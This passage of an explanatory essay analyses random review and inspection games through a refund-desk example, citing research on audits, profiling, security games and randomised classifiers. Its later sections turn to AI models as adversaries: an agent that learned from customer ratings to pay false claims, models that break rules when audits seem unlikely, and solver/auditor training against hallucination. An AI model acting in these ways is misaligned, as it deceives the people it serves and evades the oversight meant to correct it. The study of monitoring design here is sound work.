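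Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, object that learning about the system can also discourage an attack. In their example, the profile has a 60% chance of flagging an attacker, the fuller search catches 85% and the standard check catches 20%. The attacker will give up if the chance of success is below 25%. Without a trial trip, that chance is

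0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%

so the attack goes ahead. With one, an attacker who gets flagged expects only a 15% chance and gives up. An attacker who doesn't get flagged goes ahead with an 80% chance. Since that happens 40% of the time, the overall probability of a successful attack falls to 32%.

They also question whether a group can keep finding new members until one has a low score. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the group can draw on unlimited members and that the system scores each one independently. If the authorities can link the members, flagging one may lead to the rest.

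Martonosi and Barnett conclude that neither side in the debate over profiling has made a persuasive case. Supporters assume that the profile finds nearly every attacker and say little about whether the fuller search would then catch them. Barnett had already expressed doubts about the planned successor to CAPS in *CAPPS II* (2004), where he suggested making it one component of security instead of the foundation.

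Both papers suggest that better standard checks may matter more than better selection. If the standard check caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, uniform selection in Chakrabarti and Strauss's model would catch 42.8%. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, without random searches, the probability of stopping an attacker is

standard catch rate + share of attackers flagged × extra catch rate of the fuller search

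They suggest 20%, 50% and 30% as rough guesses, which gives 35%. Raising the standard catch rate by one percentage point adds one point to the total if the fuller search improves equally, while raising the share flagged by one point adds only 0.3 points. The refund desk's equivalent of a standard check is an automated test on every claim, such as matching the delivery record, and it may be a better investment than a more accurate risk score.

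### The square-root rule

Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* gives another argument against relying heavily on risk scores, one that doesn't depend on attackers adapting. It considers a population with a single offender, where the authorities know the exact probability, w, that each person is the offender. They repeatedly pick someone to check, with replacement, so they can pick the same person more than once. They recognise the offender as soon as they check that person.

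A person who receives a share s of the checks is reached after 1/s checks on average. If w is the probability that a person is the offender, the average number of checks needed to find the offender is the sum of w / s over everyone. Uniform selection among N people gives an average of N, and so does selection in proportion to risk, because s then equals w and each person adds 1 to the sum. Proportional selection finds high-risk offenders sooner but wastes checks by returning to the same innocent people.

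The sum is smallest when s is proportional to the square root of w. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that someone with nine times the average risk should get three times as many checks. Suppose 10 of 100 people each have nine times the risk of each of the other 90. Uniform and proportional selection both take 100 checks on average. The square-root rule takes 80, and a quarter of them go to the 10 high-risk people.

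Press extends the rule to checks that sometimes fail to recognise the offender. The share should then be proportional to the square root of w/p, where p is the probability that a check recognises the offender. If two kinds of offender are equally likely, but reviewers recognise the first only a quarter as often as the second, the first should get twice as many checks.

The result depends heavily on sampling with replacement. If the authorities kept a list and checked each person once, starting with the 10 at highest risk, they would need only 30.5 checks on average. A commenter on Schneier's security blog post *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010) objected that a single airport checkpoint on a given day is closer to checking each person once. Another commenter pointed out that real offenders try not to be caught, so any rule with fixed probabilities of guilt will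 fail.

Both objections apply to the refund desk. It reviews each claim at most once, so it doesn't need a rule to prevent repeat reviews within a day's claims. Customers do return, but an honest claim in March doesn't prove that the same customer's claim in April is honest, so the desk can't exempt customers it has already cleared. The square-root rule is therefore a poor formula for the desk's review rates. It is more useful as a warning against repeatedly stopping the same customers because of a score that never changes.

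### What a random sample measures

Reviewing a few low-scoring claims does little to deter fraud. Suppose that one in five of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims is false, compared with one in a hundred of the other 9,000, and that the desk uses all 500 of its reviews on the high-scoring group. Moving 100 of those reviews to the low-scoring group means catching about 15 fewer false claims a day, which costs about $1,500. The review rate for low-scoring claims rises from zero to 1.1%, which lowers the average value of a false $100 claim to the person filing it from $100 to $91.

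The main benefit of those 100 reviews is information. However many high-scoring claims the desk reviews, it learns nothing about how many false claims have low scores. A random sample of the low-scoring group gives an estimate. Over five days, the desk reviews 500 of them. If reviewers recognise four as false and have an 80% catch rate, the estimated share of false claims is

4 / (500 × 0.8) = 1%

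or 90 false claims a day. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%. But even the low end would tell a manager who had assumed that the group was clean that it contains dozens of false claims a day.

To combine this estimate with results from the high-scoring group, the desk has to allow for the different review rates, as Gibbs and colleagues' system does. The high-scoring group now gets 400 reviews, a rate of 40%, so each false claim caught there counts as 2.5 false claims, while each one caught in the low-scoring group counts as 90, before correcting for the catch rate. Adding up the catches without these weights would make low-scoring fraud look almost negligible.

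A random sample in which reviewers find nothing wrong still helps the desk estimate how large the share of false claims could be. If a share b of the claims is false and reviewers never make mistakes, the probability that 500 random reviews find none is (1 − b)^500. This falls to 5% when b is about 0.6%, so the desk can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

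If reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they review, the limit rises to 0.6% ÷ 0.8 = 0.75%, which still allows for 67 false claims a day among the 9,000. If they caught only 13.6%, like the people who approved commands in Anthropic's test, the limit would be 4.4%. A clean sample is therefore hard to interpret unless the desk has measured its catch rate, and measuring it on crude planted cases will make the result look better than it is.

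Tax authorities use random audits in this way. The US Internal Revenue Service selects some returns at random for its National Research Program and uses the results to help estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that selects other returns for audit. An authority that audited only suspicious returns would keep training its formula on the kinds of evasion it already knew about.

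Payment companies have a similar problem with the transactions they block. Cardholders usually complain about fraudulent payments that get through, but the company may never learn whether a blocked payment was genuine. Some companies therefore let through a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block. They lose some money to fraud, but they find out how many honest customers they were turning away.

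The sample has to be random within the group it represents. If reviewers choose which low-scoring claims to open, they will tend to pick the odd-looking ones, and the desk will learn little about the rest. The desk must also keep the sample separate from claims that reach reviewers for other reasons, such as customer complaints.

Random samples are much less useful for very rare events. If reviewers catch 80% of the false claims they see, the desk would need to review about 37,500 low-scoring claims, and find none false, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is false. At 100 reviews a day, that would take just over a year, and the fraudsters could have changed their methods several times by then.

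## What can an adversary gain by probing and trying again?

A claimant can learn about the refund desk's review rate by noticing which refunds are slow. This can help an adversary decide whether to cheat and with which claims. An adversary can also submit false claims until one passes, without trying to learn the policy. Random review makes it harder to exploit the policy by learning it, but can make repeated attempts more rewarding.

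### Learning the review rate

A single result reveals very little when review is random, because the same claim may get a different result next time, which wouldn't happen with a fixed threshold. At a review rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 claims is reviewed (0.95^20). At 12.5%, the rate that deters a false $100 claim, the chance is still 7%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 claims, and almost any retailer would notice that many.

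An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, model an attacker who learns from a few observations. Their example is Los Angeles airport, where police place checkpoints on the entrance roads at random and an attacker might watch for 20 days before choosing a target. The attacker starts with a belief about where the checkpoints tend to be, updates it after each observation, and then attacks whichever target looks best. For a prober who starts out thinking that every review rate is equally likely, their formula reduces to

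estimated review rate = (reviews seen + 1) / (claims submitted + 2)

After 20 claims, the prober's estimate of the review rate is 4.5% with no reviews, 9.1% with one and 13.6% with two. Someone who cheats only when the estimate is below 12.5% will therefore cheat after seeing at most one review. If the true rate is 5%, 26% of such probers see two or more reviews and wrongly conclude that fraud doesn't pay. If the true rate is 13.5%, 23% see at most one review and wrongly conclude that fraud pays. So a desk that reviews often enough to deter well-informed fraudsters will still receive some false claims from badly informed ones.

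More observations don't always help the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard protects one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99. The defender expects to lose 0.497 if the attacker makes one observation but only 0.469 if the attacker makes two. After one observation, the attacker always thinks one target is better protected and attacks the other, so the defender has to protect both about equally. After two, the attacker has often seen the guard once at each target. The attacker then considers the targets equally protected and attacks the more valuable one, where the defender can add protection.

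An and colleagues also tested how much a defender loses by planning for a fully informed attacker when the real one has seen little. In random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, the loss averaged 49 points against an attacker with one observation and 26 against an attacker with ten. Guessing the number of observations wrongly led to smaller losses, and guessing too high was safer than guessing too low. However, these attackers learned slowly. By default, they started out believing that all five targets were equally protected, as firmly as if this belief rested on 55 earlier observations. After ten real observations, that initial belief still accounted for 85% of their estimate.

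Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, are less worried about limited surveillance. Their attacker has no starting belief and takes the observed frequencies at face value. They consider zero-sum games, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In these games, the best plan against a fully informed attacker guarantees the defender a certain result whatever the attacker does, so a mistaken attacker can only do worse. They prove that a defender who uses this plan, instead of one tailored to the attacker's number of observations, gives up at most about

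√(ln(guards × targets each can cover × observations) / observations)

ignoring constant factors. The number of targets doesn't matter, but the limit falls slowly. With one guard who can cover one target, the bound in their proof is about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1.

The refund desk's game is not zero-sum, because a caught claimant loses $900 that the desk doesn't gain. Blum and colleagues show that their result can fail in such games. In their counterexample, the defender would much rather face an attack on target A than on target B, and the attacker wants only an unguarded target. The best plan against a fully informed attacker guards each target half the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent, and relies on the attacker to choose A. But an attacker who has made an odd number of observations has always seen one target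 guarded more often than the other, and attacks the less guarded one, which is B half the time. Guarding B slightly more often solves the problem once the attacker has seen enough to notice the difference. If the refund desk reviews slightly more than 12.5% of claims, as it should anyway, it can plan for claimants who know the rate, without guessing how much each of them has seen.

### Trying again

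An adversary who keeps trying may not need to know the review rate. If a caught attempt costs nothing and each attempt faces the same detection probability independently, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − q^n

Suppose the desk reviewed half of all claims, so that q was 40%. A single false claim would pass 60% of the time, and the probability that at least one of three would pass is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. The table shows the chance of at least one success at higher detection probabilities too.

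| Detection probability (q) | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This matters most where a single successful attempt would be a disaster. An organisation that wants less than a 5% chance that any of 100 unpenalised attempts succeeds must detect each one with a probability of about 99.95%.

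The formula overstates the danger if the attempts are copies of one another, because whatever exposed the first copy will probably expose the rest. It is more accurate when the attempts differ, and AI tools have made it easy to produce many versions of the same request.

Penalties change the calculation. If the first catch closes the account, the expected number of successes before it is

(1 − q) / q

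At the desk's actual detection probability of 4%, the claimant expects 24 successful false claims, worth $2,400, and eventually loses $900, for a net gain of $1,500. At 10%, the claimant expects nine successes, worth $900, which the penalty exactly cancels. The deterrence condition is therefore the same for a single claim and a whole series. Closing the account limits the claimant's gain from each account, but it doesn't reduce the review rate needed for deterrence.

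After catching a false claim, the desk could also review the account's earlier claims. If it found every false one and recovered the money, even a fraudster who stopped at the best possible moment would expect to make only about $400, down from $1,500. The first false claim would still be worth $60, so the necessary review rate would stay the same. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993) that compared audits of past and future reports. When getting caught led only to audits of future periods, people cheated until they were caught and then reported honestly for the next two periods. Compliance was higher when getting caught led to audits of their past reports.

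### The "Nag Factor"

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue against random classifiers on the grounds that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. They call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly, faces no penalty for failed attempts, and needs the classifier to make only one mistake.

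If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability q each time, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N, which shrinks with every attempt unless q is 1. A fixed version makes its random choices once and reuses them, so it labels a given input correctly either every time or never. The two versions are equally accurate on average at the first attempt, but the random one does worse over repeated attempts. If q is 90% for each of 1,000 inputs, both versions label about 900 correctly at first. After ten attempts on each input, the fixed version has still labeled about 900 correctly every time, but the random one has done so for only about 349.

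Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The defence they used, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The fixed version adds the same noise every time. The researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original defence.

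The attacker in this test never changes the image. If attackers can search for an image that the fixed version gets wrong, they can reuse it indefinitely. Lucas and colleagues also ran attacks that adjust the image to fool the classifier. Fixed and random smoothing did equally well with five or more copies, so the protection seems to come from the voting. But for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model, accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness. The researchers conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning step, but fixing the noise still nearly tripled the error rate, from 12% to 33%.

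They also acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can query a system but can't see inside it. Most people who probe a refund desk are in that position.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, that many random defences for image classifiers were weak. Their attacks on five published defences succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time, without the averaging technique that researchers had thought necessary against randomness. They also found that a classifier must learn to ignore the defence's random changes to each image to stay accurate, but the better it ignores them, the less they disrupt an attack.

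Later results are more favorable to randomness when people must spend effort or money to disguise themselves. For example, Geary and Gouk proved in 2025 that a random classifier can outperform every fixed one, though their proof doesn't consider repeated attempts. The trade-off that Gao and colleagues found for adding noise to images doesn't apply directly to random escalation, because escalation brings in a human reviewer who may notice something the classifier can't. The Nag Factor does apply, but only if the adversary loses little from each failed attempt.

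### Fresh draws and fixed draws

The Nag Factor depends on fresh draws, where the system makes a new random decision each time someone submits a case. With a fixed draw, the system decides once and reuses that decision when the same case returns, so resubmitting the case can't move it out of the group selected for review.

A false claim that one reviewer catches might still get past another. Suppose the desk reviews half of all claims, reviewers catch 80% of the false ones they see, and a fraudster can submit the same false claim up to three times at no cost.

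| What the desk does when the claim returns | Chance that it passes within three tries |
|---|---|
| Draws again and reviews again | 93.6% |
| Keeps the draw but reviews again | 74.4% |
| Keeps both the draw and the first verdict | 60% |

Only the last policy removes the advantage of trying again. It also makes a reviewer's mistake permanent, so honest customers would need a way to appeal.

Fixed draws are dangerous when they cover a whole account. If the desk permanently selected 5% of accounts and reviewed all their claims, the other 95% could submit false claims forever. A prober could learn from a single claim which kind of account they had. Less extreme fixed draws also leak information. In the earlier plan to concentrate reviews, the desk chose 40% of accounts, reviewed 12.5% of their claims and told the holders. If it kept the selection secret instead, an account holder whose first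 20 claims all went unreviewed could work out that their chance of being in the selected group had dropped from 40% to about 4%. Trial trips gave attackers the same kind of information about airport profiles.

Redrawing at intervals limits how long a safe account stays safe, but it can still weaken deterrence. Suppose the desk selects 5% of accounts each month and reviews all their claims. Someone who files ten false claims a month would get about 190 through before the desk selected their account, compared with 24 if the desk made a new draw for each claim. Both policies use the same number of reviews, but under the monthly policy a single draw decides whether all ten claims are reviewed.

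A minimum review rate for everyone would help. The desk could review 27.5% of claims from a randomly chosen tenth of accounts each month and 2.5% from the rest, which still averages 5%. A fraudster whose account was never selected for the higher rate would still expect to be caught eventually, after an average of 49 successful claims.

For refunds, the better compromise is to tie the draw to the purchase. Each purchase gets one draw, and every claim for that purchase gets the same result. A fraudster can't improve the odds by resubmitting. Because the desk refunds each purchase only once, the fraudster also can't reuse one that escaped review. The draw has to depend on something that is difficult to change, such as the order number. If it depended on the wording of the claim, a fraudster could get a new draw by rewording it.

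Recognising a repeated request is harder for an AI system that answers questions or writes code, because the requests it receives have no identifier such as an order number, and two differently worded requests may have the same purpose. Keeping track of who is asking may be easier.

### Using an account's record

A desk that uses its record of past catches can deter more cheating with the same number of reviews. In *Avoiding Tax Avoidance*, Greenberg (1984) proposed dividing taxpayers into a small group with a reasonable chance of an audit, a large group with a low chance, and a permanent list of people audited every time. Anyone caught cheating in the small group moves to the large one, and anyone caught in the large group goes on the permanent list. A taxpayer in the large group moves back to the small one if an audit finds an honest return.

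Cheats who are moved to the large group face fewer audits, but they have more to lose, because one more catch puts them on the permanent list. They therefore stay honest, and because audits are rare, they wait a long time for the one that would release them. Suppose the audit rate is 50% in the small group and 2% in the large one, and people cheat only in the small group. They then spend about 4% of their time in the small group, and the authority audits only about 4% of returns. Greenberg showed that a scheme like this can make evasion as rare as the authority likes on a given budget, provided people care enough about the future.

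The permanent list is a serious weakness if auditors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan point out that even honest taxpayers would all eventually end up on it, so the authority would have to audit everyone every time.

Harrington (1988) proposed a version in which firms can move between two groups, as Friesen (2001) explains in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Inspectors visit the first group rarely and the second often, and fines are heavier in the second. A violation moves a firm into the second group, and an inspection that finds compliance gives it a chance to leave.

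The refund desk could use this scheme if the retailer didn't want to close an account on one reviewer's judgment. The first time the desk catches a claimant, it refuses the claim and puts the account on a watch list. If it catches the claimant again while the account is still on the list, it closes the account and the claimant loses $900. The desk reviews 4% of claims from unwatched accounts and 20% of claims from watched ones. Each time a review of a watched account finds nothing wrong, the account has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the list.

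Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 claims come from people who will cheat whenever it pays. A uniform 5% review rate deters none of them, so the desk receives 1,000 false claims a day. Under the two-group scheme, they cheat while their accounts are normal and stay honest while they are on the list, where the detection probability is 16%. A normal account moves onto the list after 3.2% of its false claims, and an account on the list leaves after 2% of its claims. In the long run, these people spend 3.2 / (3.2 + 2) = 62% of their time on the list. False claims fall to about 385 a day, and the desk still needs about 500 reviews a day.

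The watch list can deter fraud even with a review rate that would normally be too low. At a 10% review rate, a false claim from a watched account would gain $20 on average. But it would also carry an 8% chance of losing the account, and with it the prospect of returning to the normal group, where a false claim gains about $97. If that prospect is worth more than $250, the fraudster does better to stay honest. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

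Cason and Gangadharan tested this with 114 students. In the heavily inspected group, complying cost 200 and the expected fine for violating was only 150, so anyone thinking only about a single round would violate. In theory, nobody will violate if a clean inspection gives a 90% chance of leaving the group, and everybody will if it gives a 10% chance. In the experiment, people violated 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. By the last three of the seven sets of rounds, when they had more experience, the gap had widened, with violation rates of 29% and 47%. Leverage seems to be real, but much weaker than the theory predicts.

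Friesen also shows that Harrington's scheme has no advantage for a regulator who wants full compliance, because the threat of being moved into the heavily inspected group doesn't deter a firm that would comply there anyway. For partial compliance, Friesen finds that regulators can save inspections by moving firms into the heavily inspected group at random and never inspecting the others. A refund desk that did this would never review the accounts outside that group, so it would have to be willing to tolerate their fraud. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, warns that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as is normal for a retailer.

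Regulators seem to benefit in practice from keeping records. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of how American industrial plants respond to environmental enforcement that depends on their records. In the model, pollution damage would rise by 164% if regulators ignored those records and fines stayed the same.

Fraudsters can return under a new name more easily than a factory can. An account stays on the refund desk's watch list for an average of 50 claims, so opening a new one is worthwhile unless it costs a great deal. If all the fraudsters did this, the desk would again receive 1,000 false claims a day, and would review them at 4% instead of 5%. Starting every new account on the watch list would stop fraudsters from escaping it this way, but honest newcomers would then face five times the normal review rate for an average of 50 claims.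 Requiring a deposit, a verified payment card or a waiting period would discourage fraudsters from replacing their accounts and burden honest newcomers less.

Adversaries can also deliberately build a good record. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* analyses attackers who know the defender is learning from their past behaviour and choose their actions partly to mislead. A refund desk should therefore keep some chance of reviewing accounts with spotless records, especially when they make an unusually large claim.

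### Account enforcement at Anthropic

Anthropic already varies its checks according to users' records. Its *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies. This resembles Harrington's two groups, although the filters are automated and the heavier treatment ends after a period of time. Other responses Anthropic listed in 2025 include automatically changing a user's request, issuing a warning and, in serious cases, suspending or banning the user. The company also checks certain organisations by hand and then gives them access to models without some of the usual restrictions.

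Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million in the next six months. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or the same people returning with new accounts. The later total also includes bans for breaking the company's rules on supported regions, so it isn't a count of dangerous requests. Outsiders can't judge whether bans deter anyone without knowing how many banned users return.

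Appeals offer a little evidence about mistaken bans. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of appeals. This isn't an error rate for all bans, because people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

### Concealed reviews and delayed penalties

Probing is harder when nobody outside the desk can tell which claims went to review. If the desk held every refund for two days, a prober would learn nothing about the review rate from honest claims and little from false ones. With a 4% chance of being caught on each false claim, 20 in a row would all pass 44% of the time, and each catch would cost the prober $900. However, about 9,500 customers a day would wait two days just to hide which claims were reviewed.

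The desk could instead pay immediately, review some claims later and then penalise the account. Honest customers would get their money at once, but a fraudster could keep cheating during the delay. Someone who files one false claim a day would collect about 29 more refunds if the desk took 30 days to act, on top of the 24 expected before the first catch. Delayed penalties therefore work best when the desk can recover earlier payments. Tax authorities have this advantage because they can examine returns from several years back. Someone who evaded tax last year has a reason to file honestly this year, since an audit now could also uncover the earlier evasion.

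Under either policy, the desk can still announce its overall review rate without revealing which claims it has reviewed.

AI companies can also check activity after the fact. In 2025, Anthropic described using some classifiers to block certain uses immediately and more powerful ones, run offline, to look for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who gets past the immediate check can't be sure of getting past the later one.

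Concealment can also damage trust. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model silently gave worse answers to some people who asked for help with training advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics objected that this would interfere with benchmarking and public-interest research, and that users could no longer trust the model's answers. Anthropic soon changed the policy and now openly switches these users to a less capable model. This lets both honest users and anyone probing for the restriction see when it applies.

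## What changes when the adversary is the AI model itself?

So far, the refund desk's adversaries have been its customers, and the AI agent has been honest. Now suppose the agent itself misbehaves. Its developer trained it partly on customer ratings, and customers who get refunds give high ratings, so the agent has learned to pay some claims even when the evidence shows they are false. It still decides 10,000 claims a day. Reviewers can check 500 of those decisions, and they recognise 80% of the bad ones they check.

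The inspection game assumes an opponent who gains by cheating, loses if caught, and adjusts to the odds. It isn't obvious that any of these assumptions holds when the opponent is an AI model.

### Gains, penalties and memory

A person who filed a false claim gained $100, but a model has no use for money, so its gain has to be defined differently. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that training gives a model an incentive to do something if it makes the model more likely to do it, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. By this definition, the refund agent gains from paying false claims because high ratings made such payments more frequent during training.

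The developer can penalise the agent by training it against the behaviour. Training changes the model directly, so it can work even if the model never anticipates the penalty. The post *alignment as equilibrium design* describes the penalties in Agarwal and colleagues' study as fine-tuning. The desk can also withdraw the agent or restrict it, for example by sending every refund above $200 to a person. These measures limit further harm from any model, but they deter only a model that foresees them and changes its behaviour to avoid them.

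A fraudster remembers which claims went to review, but a model often starts each case with no information about the others. It then can't probe for the review rate unless the desk gives it notes or a shared history. But if the developer trains the model on past cases and their reviews, the model may still learn patterns in which cases people check.

### One policy in many copies

The desk probably runs many copies of the agent at once. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they tend to treat similar claims alike. Catching one copy paying a plainly false claim is therefore evidence about every copy, whereas catching one dishonest customer is little evidence about the next.

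This can make a low review rate much more useful. At a 5% review rate, each bad payment has a 4% chance of being caught, so an adversary gets an average of 24 through before the first catch. At that average, 1,000 dishonest customers would get 24,000 false claims paid, but 1,000 misbehaving copies of one agent would make only about 24 bad payments in total if the desk stopped them all after the first catch. An agent that makes ten bad payments a day has a 34% chance of being caught within a day and a 94% chance within a week.

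But the desk has to act on what it finds. A single bad payment might be an innocent mistake, so a manager would first want to look for similar ones. Withdrawing the agent would leave 10,000 claims a day undecided, which is a strong reason to treat the payment as an isolated case. Copies can also behave differently under different instructions, so a fault that appears in only one product line may stay hidden until a reviewer opens a case from that line. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of bad payment, every copy can keep making it.

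### Do models respond to penalties?

If a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the chance or size of a penalty, no review rate will deter it. Reviews can still stop the bad decisions they catch and supply evidence for retraining or withdrawing the model, but at a detection probability of 4% they miss 96% of bad decisions.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve models respond to information about random audits and fines. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

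When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When it also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models still complied every time. Because the company would keep its saving even if fined, that fine could cancel the gain only if an audit were certain. When the prompt described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, which would cancel the saving at an audit rate of 33%, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. GLM 4.7 Flash did not comply reliably at any level of enforcement.

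The deterrence condition describes some models fairly well, while others follow the rule without a threat or break it despite one. Mentioning a weak penalty can also do harm, perhaps because the model then treats the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving fine amounts out of the prompt for models that react this way. Each combination of model and prompt had at most 25 trials, so the individual percentages are imprecise. The fines also fell on the company, so the experiment shows how models weigh costs to their employer. That may be weak evidence of whether the prospect of retraining or withdrawal would deter them.

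Urgency had a larger effect than any fine. When the prompt stated the regulation neutrally, described weak enforcement and included a user pressed by a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues suggest sending rushed requests to human reviewers.

A model that does respond to incentives may still fail to work them out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit policies. When each option came with its expected payoff, they nearly always chose the best-paying one, even if it meant leaving things out. When they saw only a description of the audit policy, they followed the incentives much less closely. Announcing a review rate may therefore deter a model less than the formula predicts, and a badly designed audit policy may do less damage than it would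 with an opponent that calculates perfectly.

### Training a solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues build the penalties into training so that they don't have to rely on a model's foresight. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a more thorough check. Both learn from the results.

In the simplest version, the solver either behaves as intended or misbehaves. It gets one reward if an audit clears its answer or no audit takes place, and a lower one if an audit finds misbehaviour. It also gets some extra benefit from misbehaving, here called the temptation, which might arise because earlier training favoured plausible guesses over admissions of ignorance. The auditor gains reward for each catch, loses some for each audit, and loses a further amount if the audit finds nothing wrong.

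As in the ordinary inspection game, each side is indifferent in equilibrium. The solver is indifferent when

audit rate = temptation / (reward for passing − reward after a catch)

and the auditor is indifferent when

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a fruitless audit)

Suppose the temptation is 1 and a catch lowers the solver's reward by 8. The audit rate is then 1/8, or 12.5%. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for every audit and loses another 2 when an audit finds nothing, the share of good answers is 9/12, or 75%. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the audit rate but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 22 increases that share to 87.5%.

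Errors raise the audit rate that deterrence requires. Suppose the solver's answer turns out the opposite of what it aimed at 10% of the time, and the final check catches 80% of bad answers but wrongly condemns 5% of good ones. Agarwal and colleagues' extended formula divides the original audit rate by

(1 − 2 × 10%) × (80% − 5%) = 0.6

so the rate rises from 12.5% to 20.8%. False accusations matter because a solver that sometimes gets punished for good answers has less to gain by giving them.

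Models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, because they don't reliably return to it after drifting away. Training can instead lead them through the same cycle as the claimant and the desk. The auditor checks less as the solver's answers improve, and the solver misbehaves more as checks become less frequent.

A developer wouldn't want the models to settle there either. The best outcome is a solver that behaves well and an auditor that rarely needs to act, but with fixed rewards the solver would then drift back towards misbehaviour. Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training to hold the models near the best outcome.

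Their method uses eight sets of rewards. A controller picks one, trains the solver for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, then trains the auditor for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed. It then scores the pair on separate problems, according to what the developer values. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller keeps an average score for each set, giving more weight to recent results. It usually picks a set that has scored well, but some randomness makes it also try sets it has less data on. This cycle runs 80 times.

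### What the experiments found

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, in both roles. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test designed to make a faulty program fail or declined. Every incorrect program the solver submitted counted as a hallucination. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all attempts on separate problems, including attempts where the solver declined.

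| Training method | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

Adaptive rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When forced to attempt the problems it had declined, the trained solver got 86% of them wrong, compared with 58% of all problems, so it was declining mostly the right ones. But a solver can also reduce hallucinations by declining too often. One trained alone with a small reward for declining cut its hallucinations to 1% by refusing 97.5% of the problems.

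On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the adaptively trained solver hallucinated 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained on fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems overall, and by the developer's scoring it did worse than the original model because it declined so often.

With fixed detailed rewards, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspector's dilemma, in which auditing earns less reward as the solver improves. That may be only part of the explanation, since well over half of the solver's attempts on separate problems were still wrong at the end of training. An auditor could also learn to decline from the reward values alone, because there was no penalty for declining to test a faulty program, while the penalty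 for an invalid test was twice the reward for catching a fault.

The study doesn't show that random human review deters deployed models. It checked every program with executable tests and used no human reviewers. The models learned over thousands of training steps, whereas a deployed model may get no update after a reviewer catches it. Most of the wrong programs were failures of ability, and the experiment did not look for deliberate deception. Each main method had only one training run. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb models' pursuit of unearned reward, but it doesn't show that the effect holds for deployed models either, since it trained models of only 1 to 2 billion parameters in a simulated setting.

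### Hidden random review

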